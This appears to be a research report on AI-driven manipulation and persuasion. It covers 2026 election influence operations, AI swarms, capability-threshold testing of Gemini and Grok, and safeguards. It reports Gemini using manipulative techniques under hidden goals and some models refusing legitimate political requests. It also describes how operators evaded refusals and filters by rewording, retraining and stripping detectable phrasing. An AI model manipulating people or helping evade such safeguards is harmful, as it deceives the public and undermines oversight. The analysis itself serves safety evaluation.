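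Governments have reached similar conclusions about elections. A classified US assessment completed in 2025 found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to unnamed sources quoted in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and Russia's was the most significant.

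The record probably overrepresents clumsy operations, because skilful ones are harder to catch and companies can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. DiMolfetta (2026) also reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the US government, the states and industry had weakened before the 2026 midterms. Investigators who share less information are likely to miss more campaigns.

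### The November 2026 US midterms

AI was far more visible in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, Xinhua reported. The project thought the 2026 figure was almost certainly an underestimate. But the total reflects how campaigns made their advertisements, and many would presumably have bought advertising anyway and filmed it with actors.

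The clearest foreign case was a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz in 2024. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

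Jessica Brandt, who wrote that analysis and previously directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots gave the claim authority by presenting it as an answer. Chatbots are most vulnerable in the first hours of a story, before anyone has published a reliable rebuttal. This weakness is serious because a falsehood timed for the last days of a campaign has to go uncorrected only briefly. Brandt also thinks chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. That is less certain, because no one has reported how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico and saw the false answer.

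After the midterms, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) concluded that neither AI ads nor foreign meddling had noticeably changed the outcome. Experts told the broadcaster that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust. Observers can rule out a huge effect from the election result, but not a small one. The Democrats did better than the polls had predicted, and an effect of 0.04% could not be detected within a polling error of even one point. A proper estimate would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see the material, and no such study of the midterms appears to have been published.

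On election day, thousands of accounts spread rumours of election fraud, many citing real power cuts and machine errors. *After the Vote*, by the monitoring group Open Measures, reports that the rumours faded considerably after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results, and that they did not lead to disruptive protests. The timing suggests that one politician's response mattered more than the volume of posts, so similar rumours could end differently if the losing side's leader endorsed them.

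### The warning about AI persona swarms

The strongest warning concerns campaigns run by malicious AI swarms, which nobody has yet shown to be in wide use. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal, and adapt to how people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once.

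Suppose a town is debating a new wind farm. A swarm of AI-run accounts might join the local gardening, parenting and football groups months beforehand and chat about ordinary things. Later, an account posing as a parent worries about noise in one group, another posing as a retired engineer mentions a turbine fire in a second group, and other accounts agree with them. Residents conclude that most of their neighbours oppose the project. No single message has to be very persuasive, because people often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think.

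Swarms could get around several obstacles that limit chatbots. They enter groups where people already talk, so nobody has to click on an advertisement. They can stay for months, so it matters less that the effect of a single conversation fades, and they can test thousands of messages and repeat whatever works. By varying their style and timing, they may also evade detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. Schroeder and colleagues add that propagandists can flood the web with false articles intended to end up in AI training data, and they point to a pro-Russian network of websites that seems to do this already.

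In the same article, Schroeder and colleagues describe a case that supports sceptics. In Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and slowness of human staff limited the operation, and that AI could remove both limits. It may, but if the content reached so few people because most users had no interest in the accounts, producing more of it would not help much. An AI swarm would have to win acceptance in groups that had ignored earlier propaganda.

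Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, media and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies their definition to Africa and distinguishes swarms from simple bot networks and from fake personas directed by people. It finds that the components of swarms are emerging, but that fully autonomous swarms have not yet been proven to be widely deployed. The Iranian journalists were fake personas directed by people, and the Russian research centre relied partly on human employees.

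Bengio and colleagues find growing laboratory evidence that AI can manipulate people, but limited systematic evidence that it does so widely in the real world or more effectively than human-written content. They think the risk could rise sharply as developers train models in new ways and people come to depend on them, or it could level off because of real-world complications. The midterms give no reason to favor the forecast of a sharp rise, but they were a poor test of swarms if nobody deployed one.

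### Harms that need little reach

The sceptics' best evidence concerns elections, where a campaign has to persuade thousands of people. Other harms can occur when far fewer people are persuaded. For example, a fraudster can profit if one person in 10,000 sends money, a response rate that would be too low for a political campaign.

The EU code's definition also covers high-stakes decision-makers. Someone who wanted to influence a central bank's decision on interest rates might need to persuade only five members of its committee, and could spend months and thousands of dollars on each, so the difficulty of reaching many people would not protect the committee. Its members have advisers, colleagues and more practice than most people at resisting lobbyists, so they might be harder to persuade than an ordinary voter. Neither the election studies nor the experiments on paid online participants can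 show how much harder.

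## Whether a manipulation threshold can be set and tested

If a model fails hacking tests, its developer can argue that it is too weak to cause severe harm. That argument is much harder to make about manipulation, because current models already change people's minds in experiments. The developer has to argue that the effect is acceptably small. Measure 4.1 of the EU code requires signatories to define tiers of manipulative ability, but nobody has agreed on how large an effect is acceptable.

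### Comparison with hacking and biological weapons

Google tests its models for all three dangers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how. For hacking, the company studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked specialists what each stage had cost the attackers. It then set the model tasks that require the same skills, such as exploiting a known software flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest tasks, while earlier models had solved six. That put it over the alert threshold, the point at which a model may be nearing the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 harder tasks that simulated whole attacks, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

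A model that can't finish a simulated cyberattack is unlikely to finish a real one, because the test tasks closely resemble what an attacker does. The result is also clear, since the model either retrieves the hidden data that marks success or doesn't. Persuasion has no equivalent test. Fraudsters and good financial advisers both talk people into investments, and the evaluator sees a shift on a scale rather than a success or a failure.

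Biological weapons fall in between. Evaluators can recognise some dangerous tasks, such as troubleshooting work with a virus, but they can't let anyone build a weapon to see whether the model helps. Google used exam questions and had experts try to extract useful help at each stage of an attack. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices had either AI models or only the internet. Google concedes that such tests may not predict real harm well and that its estimates of that harm are highly uncertain. Biological thresholds therefore also depend heavily on judgement, but evaluators have an obvious baseline in internet access alone and can observe whether a novice completes a laboratory procedure.

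The right baseline for persuasion is less obvious, since a propagandist without a chatbot could use leaflets, advertisements or paid staff. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect about three times as large when they compared the same chatbot conversations with no persuasion as when they compared them with a written message.

Ethics also limits the tests. Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability on a simulated network, but to test persuasion they need real people, whom they must not seriously harm. The stakes therefore have to be low, and nobody knows how well a result involving a dollar predicts what people would do with their life savings.

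Harm from manipulation is also hard to trace to one model. After a computer break-in, investigators can often work out what happened from the logs. But a voter who changes her mind after talking to a model has usually also talked to friends and seen the news, and may not know what persuaded her. Developers therefore have few past cases they can use to check whether they set a manipulation threshold at the right level.

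| | Hacking | Biological weapons | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable dangerous task | Breaking into a network | Some laboratory and planning steps | None that honest persuaders don't also perform |
| Clear failure | Model doesn't complete the attack | Novice doesn't complete the procedure | None, because effects are a matter of degree |
| Baseline without AI | Cost of each stage in past attacks | Internet alone | Leaflets, advertisements, human persuaders or nothing |
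| Ethical test | Simulated network | Questions and safe laboratory work | People making low-stakes choices |
| Harm traceable to one model | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to test manipulation specifically. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

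Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for a side the researchers had secretly assigned. In the explicit steering condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

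Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the US policy study, for example, they could sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaigning charity. In the finance study, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra $1 on the investments they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers later explained that the charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

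The table gives the statistically significant differences, with the three countries combined.

| Topic | Strengthened their belief | Switched sides | Agreed to act | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups more than card readers | Both AI groups more than card readers | Both AI groups more than card readers | No difference |
| Finance | Explicit steering most, cards least | Both AI groups more than card readers | No difference | Both AI groups more than card readers |
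| Health | Non-explicit steering less than cards | Explicit steering more than the other two | No difference | No difference |

The researchers also used an AI judge to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model used at least one of them in 30.3% of its responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often the model changed people's beliefs or actions on policy.

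This result makes a single threshold hard to use. The explicitly steered model would score more than three times as badly as the other under a limit on techniques, but about the same under a limit on changed minds. A limit on changed minds would also be a limit on persuasion in general rather than on manipulation, since a model told not to deceive changed minds about as well. Akbulut and colleagues accept this, and call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for that reason.

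The techniques also did not all work alike. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's environment. A simple count of techniques would therefore combine some associated with success and others associated with failure. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look useless even if it helped a little.

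The model could also be above a threshold on one topic and below it on another. It had its strongest effects in finance and its weakest in health, and an average would hide the finance result. Part of the difference may come from the comparison group. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and this made the model look weaker. The model's built-in safeguards on health topics may also have reduced its effect.

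Results also varied by country on every measure. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act and commit money, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Risk in India could therefore look lower under a threshold based on opinions but higher under one based on actions. However, these comparisons pooled the steering conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give money, regardless of who asks. To set a threshold for India, a developer would need a control group there and could not rely on a pass in the UK.

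Despite its size, the study covered only one model, text conversations and small sums of money, and it did not test the use of AI to write propaganda for other people to spread.

### How Google judged its Gemini models

Google ran a smaller version of this experiment when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It recruited 610 people in the UK and mainly measured changes in their beliefs and behaviour, because its threshold concerns misuse. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not Google told it to persuade. It was more persuasive than information cards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than the older model. Google DeepMind reported that the results were not near the alert threshold and that the model had not reached the critical level.

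Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. The results are useful evidence of what the model will write, but they don't measure how well it changes people's minds.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives a single figure for manipulation. The largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with a baseline in which people read cards instead of using AI. The number of extra people this represents depends on how many would have changed their minds without AI. If 20% of the baseline group change their minds, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, or 47%, which is 27 more people in every 100. If only 5% of the baseline group change their minds, the same ratio gives about 16%, or 11 more people in every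 100.

Google judged that a ratio of 3.6 was below its alert threshold but did not say what ratio would reach it, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came. Reporting the largest of several ratios is cautious, because a weak result on one measure can't hide a strong one on another. But the largest ratio also tends to rise by chance as evaluators add measures, so anyone basing a threshold on it would have to fix the number of measures in advance.

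Google's rules for retesting models may also suit hacking risks better than manipulation risks. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google fully reassesses a later version of a model if that version has gained important abilities that could undermine the case for releasing it. Google decides this by looking at features such as the model's size and its scores on general tests, and may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. The general checks could miss an update like the one that made GPT-4o more persuasive without making it larger.

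Google can also change an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the first threshold was a poor guess, as it may well be in such a new field. But without a published number, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google had corrected the threshold or weakened its standard.

Google still treats manipulation as a separate danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on it that covers threat models, an assessment against the critical level and independent outside testing.

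### Tests without human participants

Some developers rely on much less evidence. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) bases its judgement about manipulation on MakeMeSay, a word game that OpenAI designed. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword. The first model can't use the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of the small model Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for its predecessor, Grok 4. xAI called the game "particularly simple" and concluded that the model's persuasive abilities did not pose significant risks.

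If tricking a chatbot into saying a word were an easier version of real manipulation, a model that failed at this game should also fail at manipulating people. But the game may test a different skill from persuading a person. xAI could compare most of Grok's biology test scores with human scores, but it gave no human score for the word game.

Other evidence suggests that no single game can measure manipulation in general. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six kinds of task. In one task, a model acting as a seller answered a buyer's questions about products, some with known defects, and the researchers counted false and misleading answers. In another, the model argued for a false claim before a jury of AI models.

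The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when they had permission to, then compared the rankings across the first five tasks. The average correlation was 0.055, close to no relationship, where 1 would mean that two tasks put the models in the same order and −1 would mean the reverse order. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in the sales task. A developer could therefore make its model look safe or dangerous by choosing the test.

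These correlations are imprecise because they come from only six models. The tasks also measured different things, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The debate score measured how much the jurors' views changed, while the sales score counted misleading answers whether or not the buyer believed them. In a third task, where a committee assessed candidates, the score measured how generously the model privately rated its favourite, which is bias rather than manipulation.

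Zaman and colleagues also found that the conditions driving manipulation varied by task. Penalties for lying mattered most when models could lie about how much they valued a resource, while the difficulty of the case mattered most when they had to defend a false claim or sell a bad product. An evaluator who varied only the instructions would have missed much of this.

### How many people a test needs

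Suppose a developer wants to show that its model has almost no effect on opinion. It randomly assigns people to talk to the model about a policy or to chat about something unrelated, then asks both groups to rate the policy from 0 to 100. Assume that opinions have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 30 points. To rule out an effect of *d* points, the number of people needed in each group is:

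*n* = 2 × 30² × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ *d*²

With 1.645 in the formula, a model whose true effect is *d* points has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 term sets the chance of passing at 80% for a model with no effect. Because the formula squares *d*, halving the effect that the developer wants to rule out quadruples the number of people needed. The last column assumes a separate test for each of three topics in three countries, as in Google's studies.

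| Effect to rule out | People per group | Total for nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | About 11,100 | About 200,000 |
| 2 points | About 2,800 | About 50,000 |
| 5 points | About 445 | About 8,000 |
| 10 points | About 110 | About 2,000 |

Akbulut and colleagues' studies averaged about 370 people per group, which on these assumptions is enough to rule out an effect of about 5.5 points. Developers can reduce the number of people needed by also asking for opinions before the conversation. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, ruling out a one-point effect takes about 4,000 people per group instead of 11,100. A large company could afford a study of that size now and then, though probably not for every update.

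### How much persuasion is acceptable

The calculation assumes that the model has no effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average shift of 9.4 points. A model with that effect would almost certainly fail a test designed to rule out a one-point shift, and adding participants would make failure more certain.

The developer therefore needs a limit above the model's true effect. If the true effect is 9.4 points and the limit is 15, about 355 people per group are enough to show that the effect is below the limit. If the limit is 10, the developer needs about 31,000 per group because the effect is so close to it. Statistics can help the developer test whether the model is under a limit, but not decide what the limit should be.

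To set a threshold for hacking, a developer can start from the damage that past attacks did and estimate how much cheaper the model would make such attacks. A ten-point change in opinion can't be linked to damage in this way, because it could mean that people have learned a vaccine is safe or come to believe it is poisonous. The total harm also depends on how many people the model reaches. A low limit might lead developers to make their models worse at explaining things, and a high one might allow every model now on sale.

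One improvement would be to count only persuasion towards conclusions that are false and bad for the person. The quiz in which Claude competed with paid human persuaders came close to this, since participants earned less if they accepted a wrong answer. Claude's misleading arguments lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points. A limit on lost accuracy would not penalise a model for explaining vaccines well, and everyone can agree that a smaller loss is better. But it would not work for many political questions, which have no agreed right answer. Someone would also have to decide whether a loss of, say, 5 points was tolerable, because Claude's effect was well above zero.

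### Comparison with people or earlier models

Instead of choosing a number, a developer could require that its model be no more persuasive than a person. This limit is appealing because societies already live with human persuaders, but models have already passed some versions of it. Claude beat paid amateurs in the quiz, and Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which models also outperformed political consultants. The developer could compare its model with expert fraudsters, but few would agree to take part in a study.

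Even a model that was only as good at manipulation as a person would pose a different danger, because it can hold thousands of conversations at a time while a fraudster can hold only a few. A comparison with people could support the claim that one conversation with the model is no more dangerous than one with a skilled salesperson, but the developer would need a separate argument about scale.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is more practical. The developer can randomly assign people to one of the two models and ask both groups the same questions, which avoids having to agree on a baseline without AI. Developers use similar reasoning for other dangers. xAI, for instance, argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk of hacking because it was no better at hacking than other leading models.

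The main weakness is that a small study can easily miss a real increase. Google's study had 421 people in the group its models tried to persuade and 189 in the control group. On the assumptions used above, a comparison of that size could rule out an effect of about 6.5 points but not one of 3 points. If each of five new models were 3 points more persuasive than the last, the total increase would be 15 points, but the developer might report no significant difference every time.

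To prevent this, the developer should compare every new model with the same earlier model and have to show that any increase is smaller than a stated amount. The test could then support the claim that a release adds little risk. To show that the risk was acceptable to begin with, the developer would also need evidence that the earlier model had done little harm in use.

### Limits on manipulative techniques

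A developer could also limit how often a model uses manipulative techniques such as false urgency. This limit is much easier to test, because every response is a data point and nobody has to be harmed. Zero is a sensible target, and if evaluators find no manipulative techniques in 3,000 independent responses, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

Regular checks can also reveal when a new version of a model is worse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* uses a benchmark to measure how often models try to persuade people on such topics when asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models had improved, while Google's had got worse.

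The accuracy of the count depends on the judge. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could recognise harmful text in a set of 401 examples. They identified 84% of the examples that risked physical injury, but only 71% of those that undermined a person's autonomy, the kind closest to manipulation. Newer models may do better, and Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against thousands of human ratings. But people also disagree, for example about whether a blunt warning on smoking is an appeal to fear.

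A low rate of manipulative techniques could support a claim about how the model behaves with ordinary users, and the EU code allows developers to include such a measure in their tiers. But a low rate would not show that the model is harmless when used by a propagandist, who can instruct it to manipulate. Such instructions may not even be necessary, since Gemini 3 Pro persuaded people about policy just as well when it used far fewer of these techniques.

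### Simulated users

Evaluators can test more dangerous situations if an AI model plays the user. For instance, they could have the tested model try to talk a simulated pensioner out of her savings, which would be unethical with a real one. They could also run thousands of conversations overnight whenever the developer updated the model.

A simulated pensioner may not react like a real one. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real participants. Testing a limit on techniques with simulated users would therefore err on the side of caution, though it could raise false alarms. The error could go in either direction for a limit on changed minds, because a simulated user might be easier or harder to persuade than a person.

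Simulations are therefore best used as an early warning. A developer could run them on every version of a model and start a study with human participants when the results changed sharply. In a safety demonstration, simulations could support the claim that the developer had searched widely for manipulative behaviour, including in situations too dangerous to try on people, but not a claim about how many people the model would persuade.

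### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, the developer's investigators can find customers who run hundreds of fake accounts, and they can check whether the model uses more manipulative techniques with real users than it did in tests. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google may revise a model's safety case based on these findings.

Monitoring after release could support the parts of a safety demonstration that concern misuse and reach, which no experiment can settle. It could also supply the record a developer needs before using an old model as a reference. But it can't replace a test before release, and it has trouble detecting whether users have changed their minds, because a company can read what a user types but usually doesn't know what she believed beforehand or how she later voted.

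For monitoring to be more than observation, the developer would have to decide in advance which findings it would act on. For example, it could promise to suspend any customer who secretly uses the model to campaign among more than 10,000 people, and to restrict automated access for everyone if it finds five such customers in a month. These numbers would be judgements too, but an auditor could check whether the developer had kept its promise.

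## Whether manipulation can be blocked without blocking lawful persuasion

A developer that can't show that its model is too weak to manipulate people has to argue that its safeguards prevent harmful use. A safeguard against nerve agents can refuse requests that almost no honest user makes, but campaigners, charities and advertisers ask for help with persuasion every day, and most of what they want is lawful.

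### The same message from different senders

Suppose a county plans to close its hospital's night ward, and someone asks a model for a short message to voters: "The budget closes the night ward in March. The next nearest is 40 minutes away." Both statements are true. A residents' group emails the message to 20,000 voters under its own name. A company that wants the council voted out for its own reasons posts the same words through 500 fake accounts posing as local nurses and parents.

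The fake accounts deceive readers about who is speaking and how many of their neighbours agree. That makes the company's campaign manipulative, although every sentence in it is accurate. A safeguard that checks only the text has to treat both campaigns alike, so it either blocks the residents' group along with the company or allows both.

To tell the campaigns apart, someone has to know who is sending the message and whether the accounts belong to real people. A request for 500 versions in different voices might be a clue, but the company could ask the model for one version and vary it with other software. Even a hidden identity doesn't prove manipulation, because a real nurse who fears for her job may have good reason to post anonymously.

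Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a French advertising agency used Claude to rewrite genuine news for about 70 fake local news sites, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Many of the requests, taken individually, probably looked like ordinary editing.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to refuse some requests. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also refuse to persuade people of harmful things. They told models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, from harmless opinions to calls for mass murder, and had another model judge whether each reply attempted to persuade. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with seriously harmful acts, but when told to persuade the simulated user to commit them, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

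Results from newer models show that training can close this gap. In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the seriously harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on about 90% when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted it on 35%, so a developer can't assume refusals will carry over from one version to the next.

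Requests for help recruiting people for mass murder are easy cases because nobody has a lawful reason to make them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time when the topic was conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI. Training them to refuse more would hinder some propagandists, but it could also affect ordinary political argument. Three of the models that Kowal and colleagues tested in 2025 already refused some requests on controversial social and political issues.

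A good test must therefore measure both errors. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Scores this high suggest that the harmful requests looked different from the legitimate ones, whereas the two requests for the hospital message would look alike.

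The models did less well in longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. If an operator had an independent 6% chance of success on each attempt, 20 attempts would give about a 71% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic adds monitoring once a model is in use, but persistence still helps. Anthropic reports that in an operation aimed at Malaysian elections, Claude identified one document as political defamation and refused to continue, but the operators then negotiated milder wording and went on building the same system.

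Customers who can retrain a model can also remove its refusals. When Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, its refusal rate fell from between 9% and 39%, depending on the type of serious harm, to between 0% and 2%.

### Detection of manipulative language

A developer can also run a filter on users' requests and the model's output. The automated judge in Kowal and colleagues' study gives some idea of how accurate such a filter might be. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages overall and 77% of those on seriously harmful topics.

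The judge only had to decide whether a message was trying to persuade, and the residents' email would count as an attempt. When the researchers asked the judge to rate the strength of persuasion on a 100-step scale, it did little better than chance. A manipulation filter would have a harder task than either, because it would have to decide questions such as whether an appeal to fear is fair.

Even a fairly accurate filter would flag mostly lawful messages if manipulation is rare. Suppose users write a million political messages with a model, and 1% of the messages belong to manipulative campaigns. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 9,000 manipulative messages and 49,500 lawful ones, so about 85% of the flagged messages would be lawful. These numbers are illustrative, but the result would be similar for any filter whose false-positive rate is well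 above the rate of manipulation.

Some of the lawful messages that a manipulation filter blocks would come from people fighting manipulation. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that AI moderation has trouble distinguishing the use of a sensitive term from a mention of it, and sometimes mislabels counterspeech. For example, a fact-checker who quotes a rumour to rebut it may trigger the same filter as the person who started it.

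Propagandists can remove wording that a language filter would catch. Operators whom Anthropic caught kept lists of banned words inside their AI agents and asked Claude to remove signs of machine writing. Propagandists would also lose little persuasiveness by avoiding false urgency and similar techniques, since Google DeepMind's policy experiments found that Gemini 3 Pro was about as persuasive when it used them far less often. A language filter is therefore more useful for choosing which accounts a human should examine than for blocking messages automatically.

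### Account monitoring

Investigators who look at a whole account can use evidence that no single message contains. Anthropic describes nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which produced headlines and invented stories in fixed batches. Anthropic could recognise this activity without evaluating an argument about Bangladeshi politics.

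AI companies can also see a campaign earlier than social media companies can, because operators use the model while planning it. But they may not detect it early. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real readers.

Anthropic's report can't show what share of operations the company catches, because nobody knows how many it misses. Anthropic discovered a Russian operation in the Central African Republic only after outside researchers sent a tip. Once the content is live, the company can no longer follow it and relies on public sources and other companies' data. The operators also used VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party services to hide.

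A ban or refusal may stop only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how a group that appeared to support the Chinese government's priorities asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about the dissident Li Ying. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him, but the group posted other ChatGPT-generated text and images on X.

Monitoring is still the best available way to tell the residents' group from the company with 500 fake accounts. It also burdens lawful users, because companies have to examine political conversations to find the abusive ones. Dissidents use VPNs and false names too. One of Anthropic's nine cases involved an opposition movement in exile, and an honest movement in the same position might look suspicious at first.

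### Political-use rules

A developer can avoid judging individual messages by banning a whole kind of use. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to draft speeches, summarise polls and brainstorm slogans that a person will deliver. It prohibits campaign messages at scale, including individually tailored emails that a human reviews before sending. Campaigns also can't use OpenAI's products to run a public chatbot or choose which voters receive which message.

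Under this policy, a resident could ask ChatGPT to help with a speech about the night ward, but her group couldn't use it to produce the email to 20,000 voters. The company's fake accounts would also break the rules. OpenAI prohibits both campaigns, so it doesn't have to decide which is honest. It presents the restriction as a way to give society more time to adapt to AI. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary measure, but it doesn't show that mass emails are harmful.

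Enforcement is difficult because allowed and prohibited uses start the same way. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post finding that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Having a subscription is not a breach, since a campaign may be using it for budgets and briefings. But someone could draft a "speech" with ChatGPT and paste it into a mass email, and OpenAI would have no way to tell.

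Campaigns can also switch to another company's product, so a strict rule at one company mostly affects which product an honest campaign buys. Anthropic treats requests for campaign content as legitimate, although it prohibits deceptive campaigns. In June 2026, Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that xAI had no clear election policy.

### Labels on AI content

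Labels tell people how a message was made without changing the message. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes two kinds that the company attaches to images: signed metadata, which travels with the file, and an invisible watermark, which can survive a screenshot. OpenAI also offers a tool that checks images for both. The company accepts that such tools are not a complete solution, and Bernard points out that a determined person can strip the labels out.

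Political advertisers often put no visible label on AI-made ads. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos in the US midterms carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws.

Better compliance would help viewers recognise a fabricated video of a candidate. It would not help readers distinguish the two hospital campaigns, because the same model wrote both messages and both would carry the same label. Readers need to know who sent each message, and an AI label doesn't identify the sender.

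OpenAI has tried a more targeted approach to images. Since October 2026, it has produced cartoons when users ask for pictures that depict election interference or might discourage voting. People can still make satire or illustrate a point with images that are hard to mistake for evidence, but there is no obvious equivalent for text.

### Smaller open models

All these safeguards apply to one company's products. In the persuasion experiments, a small open model with filtered replies was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so the safeguards may only change which model a propagandist uses.

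A case from February 2026 suggests that people refused by one model already turn to others. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, which included sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). A few weeks later the user asked it to edit a report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models on local machines. OpenAI found posts with the campaign's hashtags on several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

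The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it may have made it less effective or slower. Nobody has measured this, though it would be useful to know, because a safeguard that makes a propagandist's work harder can reduce harm even if it doesn't prevent any campaign outright.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google considers a release less likely to add risk if a comparable public model has weaker safeguards. Google does not use this comparison to decide whether a model has reached the manipulation threshold. It may relax the recommended security for the model's weights for a similar reason. The framework says that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

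For a single release, this reasoning is sound. If ten unprotected models can already run a fake-account campaign, an eleventh adds little risk. But every developer can justify its release by citing the others, so standards could fall across the industry even though each decision looked sensible. OpenAI attached conditions to a similar provision in 2025. Before it lowers its requirements because of a rival, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those conditions would suit manipulation well, but OpenAI's framework no longer covers persuasion.

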